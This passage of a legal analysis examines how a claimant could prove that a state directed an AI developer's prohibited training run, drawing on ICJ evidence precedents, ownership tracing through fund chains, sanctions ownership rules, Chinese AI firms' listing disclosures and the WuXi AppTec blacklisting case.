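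In paragraphs 204 to 206 of its judgment, the Court observed that Bosnia had extensive evidence from other sources, particularly the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and had called a British general, Sir Richard Dannatt, to testify about Belgrade's relationship with the Bosnian Serbs. The Court had not agreed to Bosnia's requests for the full documents. On the inference, it said only that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that the Court might draw its own conclusions, and it went on to rule against Bosnia on attribution.

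Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh dissented. He thought the Court should have demanded the full records because they could reasonably be expected to help clarify intent and attribution. If Serbia had still refused to produce them, he would have shifted the burden of proof or allowed the freer use of inference described in *Corfu Channel*.

He had the better argument. However much other evidence there was, minutes of the army's highest body might contain an order that appears nowhere else. Serbia had also given fuller copies to the UN criminal tribunal under a promise of confidentiality, so there was a way to let judges read them while protecting its secrets. But the majority did not rule out adverse inferences. A claimant against an AI developer's home government could point out that Bosnia could draw on a criminal tribunal's archive, while the claimant has almost nothing.

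Trade law and commercial arbitration have gone further. In *Canada–Aircraft* (1999), Canada declined to give a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel details of government financing for a sale of regional jets. The WTO's Appellate Body held that panels may draw adverse inferences from such a refusal. It let stand the panel's decision not to draw one, but said it might well have done so itself. The International Bar Association's rules of evidence, which many arbitrators follow, expressly address parties that fail to produce a document after being ordered to do so. The tribunal may infer that the document would have harmed that party.

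### Myanmar's non-cooperation

Myanmar took part in the case, but it had refused to let the UN's fact-finding mission into the country. At the hearings in January 2026, The Gambia also accused it of destroying evidence to hide the scale of the killings, according to The Standard's *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence* (2026).

In its judgment, the ICJ considers Myanmar's non-cooperation when discussing the weight of the evidence (paragraphs 128 to 131), and addresses the burden of proof separately (paragraph 79). This fits the distinction between a legal and a tactical burden, because non-cooperation can affect how the judges read the claimant's evidence without changing who has to prove the case. The Court also held that Myanmar had violated a 2020 order to preserve evidence, but this was a separate breach that the Court did not need to treat as a substitute for proof of genocide.

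Evidence from third parties filled much of the gap. The IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence on Myanmar, gave both sides 40 detailed witness statements, nine analytical reports and notes of meetings with two military defectors. The judges gave considerable weight to the statements and to six of the reports. They were more cautious about the fact-finding mission, which had used the lower standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". But Marko Milanovic notes on EJIL: Talk! that they found its methods rigorous and considered it, on the whole, more credible than similar sources in earlier cases.

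A claimant against a developer's home government would probably depend in the same way on former employees, engineers who had moved abroad and any independent investigators the treaty provided for. It would also have good reason to ask the Court early for an order to preserve the company's computer logs and its correspondence with officials.

### The "only reasonable inference" test

When no document states a government's purpose, the Court can infer it from a pattern of conduct. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court set a demanding test, requiring a pattern that could only point to genocidal intent. In *Croatia v. Serbia*, it restated the test as whether genocidal intent was the only inference that could reasonably be drawn. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) describes this as the Court's approach to circumstantial proof of *dolus specialis*, the special intent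 to destroy a group, which distinguishes genocide from other mass killing.

In the Myanmar judgment, the Court first examined the history of discrimination and hate speech, the selection of Rohingya villages and victims, the sexual violence and attacks on children, and the scale and organization of the operations. It then discussed the test (paragraphs 438 to 443) and applied it to competing explanations (paragraphs 444 to 468). It rejected the counter-insurgency explanation and inferred the intent to destroy from this circumstantial evidence, as Keitner (2026) notes in *Parsing the ICJ's Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar*.

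The six dissenters thought that other explanations remained reasonable, and they disagreed with the majority partly over what counts as a competing explanation. The majority examined the forced displacement of the Rohingya among the factors relevant to inferring genocidal intent, while the dissenters thought displacement could explain the same events without that intent. Klamberg points out that both groups accepted that genocidal intent need not be the only intent. They differed over whether the evidence allowed a judge to find only the other intent.

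This test is about intent, and the Court has not adopted it for state direction. Its logic still applies, because a court that must be fully convinced cannot find state direction while the evidence reasonably supports the explanation that the company acted alone. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the judges thought the evidence supported a similar explanation. They said all the indications were that officers on the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the Srebrenica killings without instructions from Belgrade.

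For a training run, some of the explanations that a government might offer would exclude state direction and others would not.

| Explanation for the run | Does it exclude state direction? | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| The company wanted a better commercial product | No, because officials could have ordered a run that also suited the company | Business plans from before any contact with officials |
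| The company guessed what the government wanted and acted on its own | Yes | Whether officials asked for a model of this size |
| Officials knew about the run and did nothing | Yes, if they did no more than tolerate it | Inspection reports and what officials did next |
| One official gave the order without permission from above | Probably not, if the official was acting in an official capacity | The official's role and the channel used |

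The hardest explanation for a claimant to exclude is that the company anticipated what ministers wanted without being asked. A company that depends on public contracts has good reason to do this, and the outside evidence would look much the same as if ministers had asked. Intent to destroy a group can be inferred from how soldiers behave, for instance when they shoot at people who are running away. A training run, however, uses the same chips and software whether the company or a minister decided on it, so the claimant has to look for evidence of who decided in contracts, messages and testimony.

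### The European Court and an absent respondent

The European Court of Human Rights has more explicit rules for a state that withholds evidence. It says it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it gives the phrase its own meaning and accepts proof from strong, clear and consistent inferences or from unrebutted presumptions of fact. When only the authorities know what happened, as when someone dies in police custody, the court may put the burden on them to give a convincing explanation. Its rules also allow it to draw whatever inferences it thinks appropriate when a party withholds evidence or stops taking part in the case.

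The European Court of Human Rights relied on this approach in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (July 2025). The case covered the conflict in eastern Ukraine from 2014, the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in July 2014, which killed 298 people, and the full-scale invasion of 2022. Russia argued its case at the first hearing, in January 2022, but stopped taking part after the Council of Europe expelled it that March. The Court continued without Russia and relied on a large amount of material from international organizations, governments and criminal investigations, rather than accepting the allegations simply because they went unanswered.

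On MH17, the judges concluded that the missile came from territory held by pro-Russian separatists. They held Russia responsible for the acts of both its soldiers and the separatists, so they did not need to establish which had fired it.

That last step limits what a claimant in an AI dispute could take from the judgment. Russia's absence made it easier for the Court to accept the evidence, but Russia was responsible for the separatists because of its broader relationship with them, so no one had to prove that it gave an order to fire. A claimant who had to prove that officials directed a particular training run could not rely on a broader relationship instead. In any case, the European Court could hear a dispute about a limit on computation only if the claimant could present it as a violation of human rights.

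### What a developer's closed records could prove

A claimant may ask for the developer's training logs, its contracts with the government and the minutes of their meetings, and receive nothing. It then matters who refused. If the company refused on its own, its silence does not count as the state's. If the government ordered the company not to answer, that order is an official act and shows that the government could control the company's records, but not that it controlled the training run.

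An innocent government could have strong reasons to refuse to hand over records. Training logs can reveal how a developer builds its models, which is valuable information to competitors, and contracts may describe military uses or how a data centre is protected. The state asking for the records might be home to the developer's main rivals. Under the International Bar Association's rules, a party may withhold a document on grounds of commercial confidentiality or official secrecy if the tribunal finds those grounds compelling.

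A government's reasons for withholding evidence become less convincing when the Court can offer a safer way to inspect it. The Court could let an independent expert read the contracts in the company's offices and report only whether they specify a model above the treaty's limit, without revealing technical details. A government that rejected this as well would have to explain what it was still protecting. An inference from the refusal would also be more persuasive if the refusal were narrow. If the government handed over three years of meeting records except those from the week when the company decided to enlarge the run, the judges would have more reason to suspect that the missing records concerned that decision.

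Even then, the refusal would mainly strengthen an existing case. The claimant might have testimony from a former employee who attended the meeting, and emails showing that the company changed its plans the next day. The refusal to produce the minutes could then help the judges rule out that the company had acted alone. If the refusal were the only evidence, the judges would have to guess what the minutes contained, and the Court declined to make such a guess against Britain in 1949 and Serbia in 2007.

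Destroying records would look worse than withholding them, because trade secrecy and national security don't usually require a government to delete its own files just after another state complains. But officials who had only known about the run and failed to stop it would also have something to hide, and they might delete the same messages as officials who had ordered it.

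## Tracing who owns an AI developer

Company registries, stock exchanges and foreign investors may hold records of who owns a developer, even if a government closes the developer's own files. An investigator would probably start with those records to find the beneficial owner, the person or body that ultimately owns or controls the company, whatever name is on the share register.

### From the share register to the owner

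A share register lists legal owners. If the company's shares trade on a stock exchange, the largest holder listed may be the clearing house, which holds shares for the customers of many brokers. In a private company, it may be a holding company that few outsiders have heard of. For every name, the investigator has to find out who provided the money, who decides how to vote the shares, and since when.

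Holding companies are the easiest owners to trace if their registers are public. The investigator records each owner's percentage stake and votes, then repeats this at each level up until the chain ends at a person, a public body or a company with no dominant owner. Often the search stops earlier, at a company registered in a jurisdiction that keeps its registers closed.

An investment fund separates the people who supply money from those who vote the shares. Suppose a state pension scheme invests in a commercial fund, which buys 10% of an AI developer. The fund's manager normally votes that 10%, and the pension scheme's officials may not know that the scheme has money in AI.

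Many venture capital funds are limited partnerships, in which the limited partners supply nearly all the money but do not manage the fund. The general partner manages it and decides how it votes its shares, sometimes after contributing 1% of the money or less. A ministry could therefore supply 99% of a fund's capital and have no say over the developer, while a state company that supplied the other 1% as general partner controlled the fund's votes. The investigator needs the partnership agreement because it may give a limited partner a seat on the investment committee or the right to dismiss the general partner.

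A nominee holds shares in its own name for someone else under a private agreement. The best way to identify the real owner is usually to find out who supplied the money to buy the shares and who receives the dividends. A shared address or director is weaker evidence, since one corporate services firm may provide both to hundreds of unrelated companies. Shareholders registered as separate owners can also agree to vote together or as one of them directs.

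Some groups control a company through contracts instead of shares. Chinese technology companies have often done this because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in certain industries. Typically, Chinese founders own the operating company on paper but sign contracts that pass its profits to a parent company registered abroad, give the parent their votes and allow it to buy their shares. Foreign investors then buy shares in the parent. Anyone who read only the Chinese register would conclude that the founders owned the business outright. A state body could use similar contracts to obtain votes in a developer without appearing on any register.

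### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a state fund owns 60% of company A, A owns 51% of company B, and B owns 30% of an AI developer. The fund's look-through stake, meaning its economic share of the developer, is the product of the percentages along the chain: 0.60 × 0.51 × 0.30 = 0.0918, or about 9.2%. If the developer paid a $100 million dividend and each company passed on its share, the fund would receive about $9.2 million.

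The fund's voting power does not shrink in the same way. With 60% of A, it can normally choose A's directors, and they decide how A votes its 51% of B. B's directors then vote the whole 30% of the developer as a block. The other shareholders in A and B have more than two thirds of the economic interest in that block, but the fund can outvote them at each level. (This assumes that every share has one vote and that no agreement requires a larger majority.)

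Suppose the fund also owns 55% of company C, which holds another 22% of the developer. Some legal rules add up the full holdings of every company in which the state has a majority. Under such a rule, the state's share exceeds 50%.

| Chain | Look-through stake | Share counted by adding majority-controlled holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Through A and B | 60% × 51% × 30% = 9.2% | 30% |
| Through C | 55% × 22% = 12.1% | 22% |
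| Total | 21.3% | 52% |

A state can own about a fifth of an AI developer and still control it. Investigators should report both the state's ownership share and the extent of its control, and explain how they determined each.

The total in the right-hand column can also change abruptly. If A sold 2% of B and kept 49%, the look-through stake would fall only from 21.3% to 20.9%, but the adding-up rule would no longer count any of B's 30%, and the state's share would fall from 52% to 22%. The fund might have lost very little real influence, because 49% is often enough to win a vote when the other shares are spread among many small shareholders. A government that knew the rule could arrange its holdings to stay just below the threshold.

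Even without C, the fund might control the developer. If shareholders with only 55% of the votes took part in a meeting, B's 30% would be a majority of the votes cast. But if a founder held 40% and always attended, B would need allies to win a contested vote. The investigator therefore needs attendance and voting records as well as each shareholder's percentage of the votes.

### Rules that use ownership thresholds

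The best-known adding-up rule comes from the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers economic sanctions. Under its 50% rule, sanctions that freeze a person's or company's property also cover any company in which sanctioned parties together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. If sanctioned parties own at least half of an intermediate company, its holdings count in full. In an example from the Treasury's guidance, quoted on the OFAC Lawyer website, a sanctioned person owns 50% of A and 10% of B, while A owns 40% of B. A's 40% and the person's 10% add up to 50%, so B's property is frozen too, although the person's look-through stake in B is only 30% (half of A's 40%, plus the 10% held directly).

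If the United States had sanctioned the state fund in the worked example, the Treasury would count the fund's share of the developer as 52%. The Treasury's rule concerns ownership rather than control, so a general partner's power to vote a partnership's shares would not count unless the general partner also owned enough of the partnership.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the same threshold for export controls in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the affiliates rule. The bureau keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified American goods and technology. Before the rule, these restrictions applied to a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary only if the bureau listed it by name, and the bureau worried that listed companies would create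 new subsidiaries to avoid them.

In the bureau's example, one listed company owns 35% of company C and another owns 15%. Their combined stake is 50%, so C is subject to the stricter of the two owners' restrictions. Company D is subject to the same restrictions because C owns half of it, even though the listed companies' combined indirect stake in D is only 25%. Each further link of exactly 50% would halve that stake, but the restrictions would still apply in full.

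The bureau also treats a significant minority stake, or directors shared with a listed company, as a warning sign that calls for more checks. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much, it must resolve the question, obtain a licence or find an exemption before shipping. This rule works for sales because an exporter can postpone them, but a court could not find a state responsible for a training run merely because the size of an ownership stake was unknown.

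The affiliates rule is suspended as of December 2026. The government first suspended it for a year from November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension until 10 January 2027. The Treasury's 50% rule still applies.

Adding holdings together makes sense for sanctions and export controls, where officials want a clear threshold that is hard to evade. It is less reliable as evidence of control. In the worked example, one fund controls both chains and can make them vote together. If the 30% and the 22% belonged to the investment funds of two rival provinces, the total would still be 52%, but there might be no single official who could cast all those votes. A claimant would have to show who coordinated the two funds.

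The main international standard on beneficial ownership comes from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. The standard counts only human beings as beneficial owners. Countries should first look for people with a controlling ownership interest, and may set the threshold for that interest at 25% or lower. If they find nobody or are left in doubt, they should look for people who exercise control by other means. If they still find nobody, they should record a senior manager.

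A registry that requires a human name is poorly suited to recording state ownership. When a chain of holdings ends at a ministry, the registry may list the chief executive of a state company, who owns none of it. A treaty investigator would learn more from the ministry's name, so the term "beneficial owner" here includes public bodies. A 25% ownership threshold can also mislead, because three public bodies with 20% each would together hold 60% of a developer without any of them reaching it.

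### What Zhipu and MiniMax disclose

Two Chinese developers of large AI models, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their filings contain far more information than an unlisted company would normally publish, and they are relatively good evidence because a company can face legal liability for false statements in a prospectus.

Zhipu's legal name in English is Knowledge Atlas Technology, so an investigator who searched only for "Zhipu" could miss its filings. *Company Information*, an entry in etnet's Hong Kong financial database, lists the chairman, Liu Debing, as a major shareholder. On 8 January 2026 he had an interest in 91,640,723 shares. These were 40.81% of his class of shares but 20.82% of the whole company, so reporting the class percentage as his stake in the company would overstate it nearly twofold.

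A list of major shareholders can still miss state money. Hong Kong law requires shareholders of listed companies to declare interests of 5% or more, so funds belonging to ten cities could each own 4% without appearing on the list. A declared interest can also include shares held by companies that the investor controls, so it reflects voting power better than economic stake. In the worked example, the state fund would have to declare 52% rather than 21.3%.

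Zhipu's listing raised about HK$4.35 billion, according to Conventus Law. Eleven cornerstone investors, who commit in advance to buy a set amount, supplied more than two thirds of it. A prospectus names cornerstone investors, but each may be a fund with its own owners, so an investigator would have to trace the ownership of all eleven. Conventus Law also mentions the company's deep roots in Tsinghua University, a leading Chinese university. University origins may explain how the founders know certain officials, but they are not a shareholding.

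MiniMax's ownership is harder to interpret because its shareholders' votes are not proportional to their economic stakes. On the cover of its listing document, MiniMax describes itself as a Cayman Islands company "controlled through weighted voting rights". Each Class B share has ten votes on most matters, while each Class A share has one. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* gives stakes of 13.7% for the e-commerce group Alibaba, 6.4% for the games company miHoYo and 2.6% for the internet company Tencent.

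Yicai Global calls these companies and the investment firm IDG controlling shareholders, which is hard to reconcile with the cover of the listing document. If insiders held 30% of a company in ten-vote shares, for example, an investor with 13.7% in one-vote shares would have only 3.7% of the votes. In the worked example, if founders owned 20% of the developer in ten-vote shares, the state's 52% stake would give it less than 19% of the votes.

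*Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax's IPO* (The Star, 2026) reported that Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund was also backing MiniMax's offering, through which the company planned to raise at least HK$3.83 billion. A claimant who found "state investment" in MiniMax would therefore have to identify the state, because an Abu Dhabi shareholding would not be evidence that the Chinese government had directed the company.

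A prospectus has other gaps as evidence of state direction. It describes ownership around the time of the listing, while a prohibited training run might happen two years later. It usually names the investment funds that hold shares, but may not list all of their investors. Companies have to disclose continuing business with large shareholders, as MiniMax did with Alibaba, but Hong Kong's listing rules normally exempt Chinese government bodies from that requirement. Plans for spending the proceeds are also broad. Zhipu set aside about 10% of its net proceeds, HK$417.3 million, for working capital and general corporate purposes. An entry this general doesn't show whether the money would help pay for a particular training run.

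### The WuXi AppTec case

In 2026 an American judge examined a government's ownership evidence in detail. The US Department of Defense publishes a list of "Chinese military companies" under a law called Section 1260H. A company can qualify if the Chinese military or certain state bodies own or control it, or if it is affiliated with them. The law defines affiliation as a "close formal or informal association". Since 30 June 2026 the department has been barred from contracting with listed companies.

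The list the department published on 8 June 2026 contained 188 companies (Werner, Wong and colleagues, 2026, *WuXi AppTec Added to DOW's 1260H List*). They included Alibaba and Tencent, both shareholders in MiniMax, and WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that researches and manufactures drugs for other firms. WuXi AppTec's spokesperson called the listing "clearly a mistake" and denied any state ownership, control or affiliation, according to AFP's *WuXi AppTec sues Pentagon over blacklisting*.

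The Department of Defense published a one-sentence justification. WuXi saw the reasoning behind it only after suing, when the department produced parts of an internal report dated 29 May 2026. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia compared each of the report's three grounds with the documents cited for it.

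| Ground for listing WuXi | What the department concluded | What its source showed |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect ownership by the commission that supervises China's central state companies | A fund of the state aviation group AVIC owned 5.32% of WuXi | WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the fund's portfolio |
| Indirect affiliation with the state agency for defence science | WuXi obtained approval for studies in partnership with five universities that the agency supervised | Other organisations, largely global drug companies, applied for approval; WuXi was a third-party laboratory |
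| Indirect affiliation with the Chinese army | A WuXi subsidiary obtained approval for a study with an army hospital | The drug company Novo Nordisk applied; the subsidiary was one of three laboratories |

The department confused the percentage of the fund invested in WuXi with the percentage of WuXi that the fund owned, and the judge called its conclusion about ownership "flat-out wrong". An investigator can calculate the percentage owned by multiplying the percentage of the fund invested in the company by the fund's total value, then dividing by the company's value.

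WuXi calculated that a 5.32% stake would have been worth about $850 million in 2019, more than 40 times the fund's total assets at the end of that year. WuXi said the fund had bought about $200,000 of shares on the open market, roughly 0.001% of the company. The sources cited in the department's own report were enough to show the error, so the judge did not need to adopt WuXi's figures.

The department had also counted the same evidence twice. It cited a 2019 web post for the 5.32% holding and a 2024 article for a further "undisclosed investment", but the article described the same holding from 2019. Two sources can look like separate evidence when both describe the same event. The evidence was also old, and a holding from 2019 is weak evidence of who owned a publicly traded company in 2026.

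The affiliation evidence had a similar flaw. All of it came from one Chinese government table of approvals for using human genetic material in drug studies, and the table listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. It also listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with Peking University, one of the five universities. The judge observed that the department's reasoning would make Michigan a Chinese military company too.

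The department lost even though the standard of proof strongly favours governments. In such cases, the US District Court for the District of Columbia asks whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate, not whether the evidence makes a fact more likely than not. It also gives officials extra deference on national security. A claimant's ownership evidence would have to meet a far higher standard before the International Court of Justice.

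On 7 August 2026 the judge blocked the listing while the case continued. He found that WuXi was likely to win, but he did not rule that it had no ties to the Chinese state, and he left open whether the fund's actual holding could count as indirect ownership. In a case about the drone maker DJI, another judge of the same court had read the law as requiring some degree of control. The department could list WuXi again if it described the evidence accurately and explained why that evidence met the legal test.

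In November the department took WuXi off the list. The removal was "without prejudice to relisting the entity on additional or supplementary grounds", according to the official notice quoted in *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (EconoTimes, 2026) stresses that the court had not decided whether WuXi ultimately qualified for the list.

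Within weeks of the listing, customers had cancelled contracts and begun moving work to competitors, and WuXi could not expect to recover those losses from the government. An AI developer falsely said to be state-owned might likewise lose its foreign customers and chip suppliers long before any court examined the evidence. Showing the company the calculation before publishing it would take little effort and could prevent such mistakes, since WuXi would presumably have spotted the error at once.

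### From ownership to the training run

Even if the investigator avoids all these mistakes and proves that the state fund controls 52% of the developer's votes, that alone proves very little about who directed a particular training run. Shareholders elect directors, approve mergers and vote on issuing new shares, but they seldom vote on how much computation to use for a model. The company's managers would normally make that decision, perhaps with the board's approval if the run was expensive.

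The claimant would need to trace the fund's influence through those people. Useful evidence might include board minutes in which the fund's representative proposed the larger run, a message in which a ministry told that representative how to vote, or the dismissal of a manager who had refused to exceed the treaty's limit. The International Law Commission's approach requires the claimant to show that the state used its ownership to direct the run, and the claimant could not show this without such evidence.

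Dates can easily settle some of these questions. If the fund bought its shares after the training run had finished, its votes cannot have caused the run. If it acquired a majority in March and replaced the board in April, and the new board tripled the planned computation in May, the sequence would be much more incriminating. Even then, a state fund can seek profit like any other investor, and the new directors might have enlarged the run because they expected a better model to earn more money.

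A small stake can matter more than a large one if it carries special rights. Some governments hold a "golden share", which lets them veto certain decisions or appoint a director however little of the company they own. The investigator should read the company's constitution and any shareholder agreements before dismissing a state holding of 1%. But the power to veto a run does not prove that the state ordered it.

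Ownership evidence would be more useful for a claim that the state failed to prevent the run, because the claimant would have to prove influence, among other things, as in *Bosnia v. Serbia*. A government with 52% of a developer's votes could hardly deny having influence over the company.

Tracing the owners also shows the claimant where to look for more evidence. If the chain of ownership runs through companies A and B, both companies' files should contain voting instructions, and some of their minority shareholders or former directors may be willing to talk. Grants, loans and contracts can give officials influence without any shares, so the investigator has to trace those separately.

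## From state support to state orders

Ministries award grants to AI developers, state banks lend to them at low interest, public computing centres rent out chips below the market price, and the armed forces buy finished models. An investigator can often find some of this support in public records. It is much harder to show that the support came with an order to carry out the prohibited training run.

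### How investigators trace support

| Form of support | Where to look | What the records might show about a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Award notices, the ministry's budget, the grant agreement, the company's accounts | Which project the money was for |
| Investment from a state fund | The business register, the partnership agreement, minutes of the investment committee | Why the fund invested and what conditions it set |
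| Cheap loan | The loan agreement, the bank's accounts, any state guarantee | What the developer told the bank it would do with the money |
| Subsidised computing power | Invoices, vouchers, the computing centre's allocation records | How many chips the developer used, when, and who approved this |
| Cheap electricity | The tariff decision, the grid connection agreement, electricity bills | When the data centre used the most power |
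| Procurement contract | The tender notice, the contract and its amendments, delivery records | What kind of model the customer asked for |

A grant usually has a stated amount, but other support may come as a favourable price, and the investigator then has to calculate the subsidy by comparing what the developer paid with what a similar company would have paid. If a state bank lends the developer $500 million at 2% interest when comparable borrowers pay 6%, the subsidy is worth about $20 million a year. If a public computing centre rents the developer 10,000 chips for 90 days at $1 per chip per hour below the market price, the discount comes to $21.6 million (10,000 chips × 2,160 hours × $1). A data centre drawing 100 megawatts for the same 90 days uses 216 million kilowatt-hours, so a discount of two cents per kilowatt-hour saves about $4.3 million.

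The loan and the chips are worth roughly the same, but the chips would be much better evidence. The developer could spend the loan on almost anything, whereas someone at the computing centre had to approve the use of 10,000 chips for 90 days. The developer may also have said in its application what it wanted them for. But that official may not have known the size of the whole run, particularly if the developer combined chips from several centres.

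### Chinese and American programmes

Much of China's public investment in AI goes through government guidance funds, which put state money into favoured industries and try to attract private investors. According to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, these funds have raised commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) over two decades, and nearly a quarter of their capital between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms. The total is about twenty times the record high that the American Small Business Investment Company programme reached in 2025, which implies that the programme held roughly $55 billion. That programme supports private funds that invest in many kinds of small business, so neither total measures spending on AI.

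Headline figures can also overstate how much of the money comes from the state. *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund* (Song, 2026) describes a 20 billion yuan AI fund in which the city will use a "small investment" to attract "large capital" from the private sector. *China announces a state-backed AI fund* (Nover) reports that a national venture capital fund announced in March 2025 is supposed to bring in $138 billion over 20 years from local governments and private firms. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Oct. 31)* (2025) covers a 51 billion yuan fund for strategic industries, started by the commission that supervises China's central state companies. The fund's manager, China Reform Holdings, planned to contribute only about 15 billion yuan, so an investigator would have to find out who was supplying the rest.

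Tracing money from China's 60 billion yuan national AI fund would take several steps. *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* (Ma and Tan, 2025) reports an official's announcement that the industry and finance ministries had established the fund jointly. *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (Cao, 2025) adds that the fund makes equity investments. According to zhangxinyue (2025), writing on the Chinese business site TMTPost, all 60 billion yuan came from the third phase of the state semiconductor fund known as the Big Fund, rather than directly from the ministries. That fund has 344 billion yuan from 19 state investors, including the finance ministry and six large state banks. Guozhi Investment manages the AI fund, so its files are probably the best place to learn who chose a particular developer and on what terms.

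The size of a state investment matters as well as its source. The Information reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek closed its first funding round in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan. That is nearly as much as the national AI fund's entire capital. If the fund had joined such a round, it would probably have supplied only a small share of the money, and the other investors might have had more influence over how DeepSeek spent it.

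Some support never appears in a developer's accounts because it goes to the developer's suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, contrasts the Chinese government's heavy financial support for large semiconductor companies with its policy of keeping the software field open. An AI developer might therefore benefit mainly by buying cheaper chips.

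American developers receive public money partly through procurement. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic later refused to give the military unconditional use of its software, and by the end of April 2026 the two sides had only recently begun to repair relations, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). A claimant who used such a contract as evidence of control would have to explain why the government could not even secure the terms of use it wanted.

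### Nicaragua v. United States

Before the Court decided *Bosnia v. Serbia*, *State Responsibility for Genocide* (Milanovic, 2006) predicted that the main difficulty in the case would be establishing the facts rather than applying the law. Nicaragua had faced the same difficulty twenty years earlier, although it had unusually strong evidence of state support.

In the early 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Congress openly authorised up to $24 million for operations in Nicaragua in the 1984 financial year. According to press reports, the rebel force grew from about 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983. The International Court of Justice found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra group, and that the rebels had planned some operations in at least close collaboration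 with American advisers.

Nicaragua pointed out that new American money had come before every contra offensive, and argued that the United States must have decided when each one began. The judges accepted that the contras might have had to wait for the money, but said this did not show that the United States made each payment to set off a particular offensive, or that it had planned that offensive. A state loan that reaches a developer a month before a prohibited run presents the same problem, because the developer may have been unable to start without the loan and the lender may still have had no part in the decision.

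The contras' dependence on American help did not prove that the United States directed them either. Washington could have controlled them by threatening to cut off aid, but the Court needed evidence of how far it had used this power. The contras also kept fighting after October 1984, when American law stopped allowing military aid, so they were not completely dependent on it. The Court concluded that even general control over a highly dependent force would not show that the United States had directed the killing and kidnapping of civilians, because the contras could have committed those acts on their own.

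Nicaragua did prove, however, that the United States was responsible for mining its ports in early 1984. The director of the CIA had told a Senate committee that President Reagan had approved the agency's plan to mine the ports, and press reports quoting administration sources said that Latin Americans working for the CIA had laid the mines. Reagan later said on television that Nicaraguan rebels had planted them. The Court found that the CIA had paid the men who laid the mines, that they had acted on its instructions, and that American agents had supervised them.

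The Court reached the same conclusion about several attacks on ports and oil installations, but not about an air raid on Managua airport. According to a press report, the rebels who claimed responsibility for the raid had bought the plane from the CIA, but Nicaragua had no evidence that the agency had planned the attack.

American money and equipment played a part in both the contras' campaign and the mining. But for the mining, Nicaragua could also prove that the United States had approved the particular operation, given instructions for it and supervised it.

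### Bosnia v. Serbia

In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the International Court of Justice (2007) considered what it meant for a government to pay another force's officers. An office in Belgrade handled the salaries, promotions and pensions of some Bosnian Serb officers, and Belgrade had processed General Mladić's promotion in June 1994. Bosnia argued that the officers therefore still belonged to the Yugoslav army. Serbia replied that Belgrade had merely confirmed a promotion the Bosnian Serb authorities had already decided.

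The judges looked at who commanded the officers. The Bosnian Serb president had appointed them, and they answered to the Bosnian Serb leadership. Without evidence to the contrary, the Court assumed that their orders came from that leadership. If a ministry paid the salaries of engineers at an AI developer, an investigator would likewise have to ask who hired them, who assigned their work and who could dismiss them.

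The Court also noted that Belgrade and the Bosnian Serb leaders had disagreed over strategy, which was evidence that the Bosnian Serbs had some real independence. A developer's public quarrel with its government, like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, would similarly help an accused state unless the claimant could show that the two had staged it.

Some evidence connected Belgrade more closely to the attack on Srebrenica. A Dutch research institute recorded that two Western intelligence services thought Bosnian Serb operations that month had been coordinated with Belgrade, and a CIA study found indications that Yugoslav forces might have joined the battle. But neither study found evidence that Belgrade had taken part in the massacre that followed. Bosnia asked the Court to assess Belgrade's control over the genocide as a whole, but the Court applied the effective control test to each operation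 separately.

A claimant with very good evidence could still lose because of this distinction. Emails might prove that officials helped plan a national AI project and knew it included a large model, without showing who decided to exceed the treaty's limit.

Bosnia also proposed a less demanding test, which the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had adopted. Under this "overall control" test, a state is responsible for an organised armed group if it supports the group and also helps to organise or plan its general activities. There is no need to prove that the state ordered the particular act. The Court rejected the test for state responsibility, saying that it stretched the required connection "almost to breaking point". Chen and colleagues report an argument that the test would suit cyber operations better, because states often work through groups whose links to them are informal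 and deniable. They think it is too early to say that the law has changed. Even if it has, the tribunal designed the test for armed groups rather than companies such as AI developers.

### DRC v. Uganda

The Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Uganda of creating and controlling the Movement for the Liberation of the Congo, a rebel group led by Jean-Pierre Bemba. Uganda admitted helping the group, but said it had given "just enough" military support to achieve its own aims. Congo cited a book by Bemba to prove its claim.

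The International Court of Justice (2005) found that the cited pages of Jean-Pierre Bemba's book did not support the claim that Uganda had created his rebel group. The book did describe Ugandan instructors training his men, but Bemba had insisted in November 1999 that he controlled the campaign.

Much of Congo's other evidence failed because it was uncorroborated, second-hand or partisan, or because the documents did not support Congo's claims. The Court set aside a Human Rights Watch report, part of a UN report that acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts, and a statement that a deserter had prepared for the case with a Congolese military commission.

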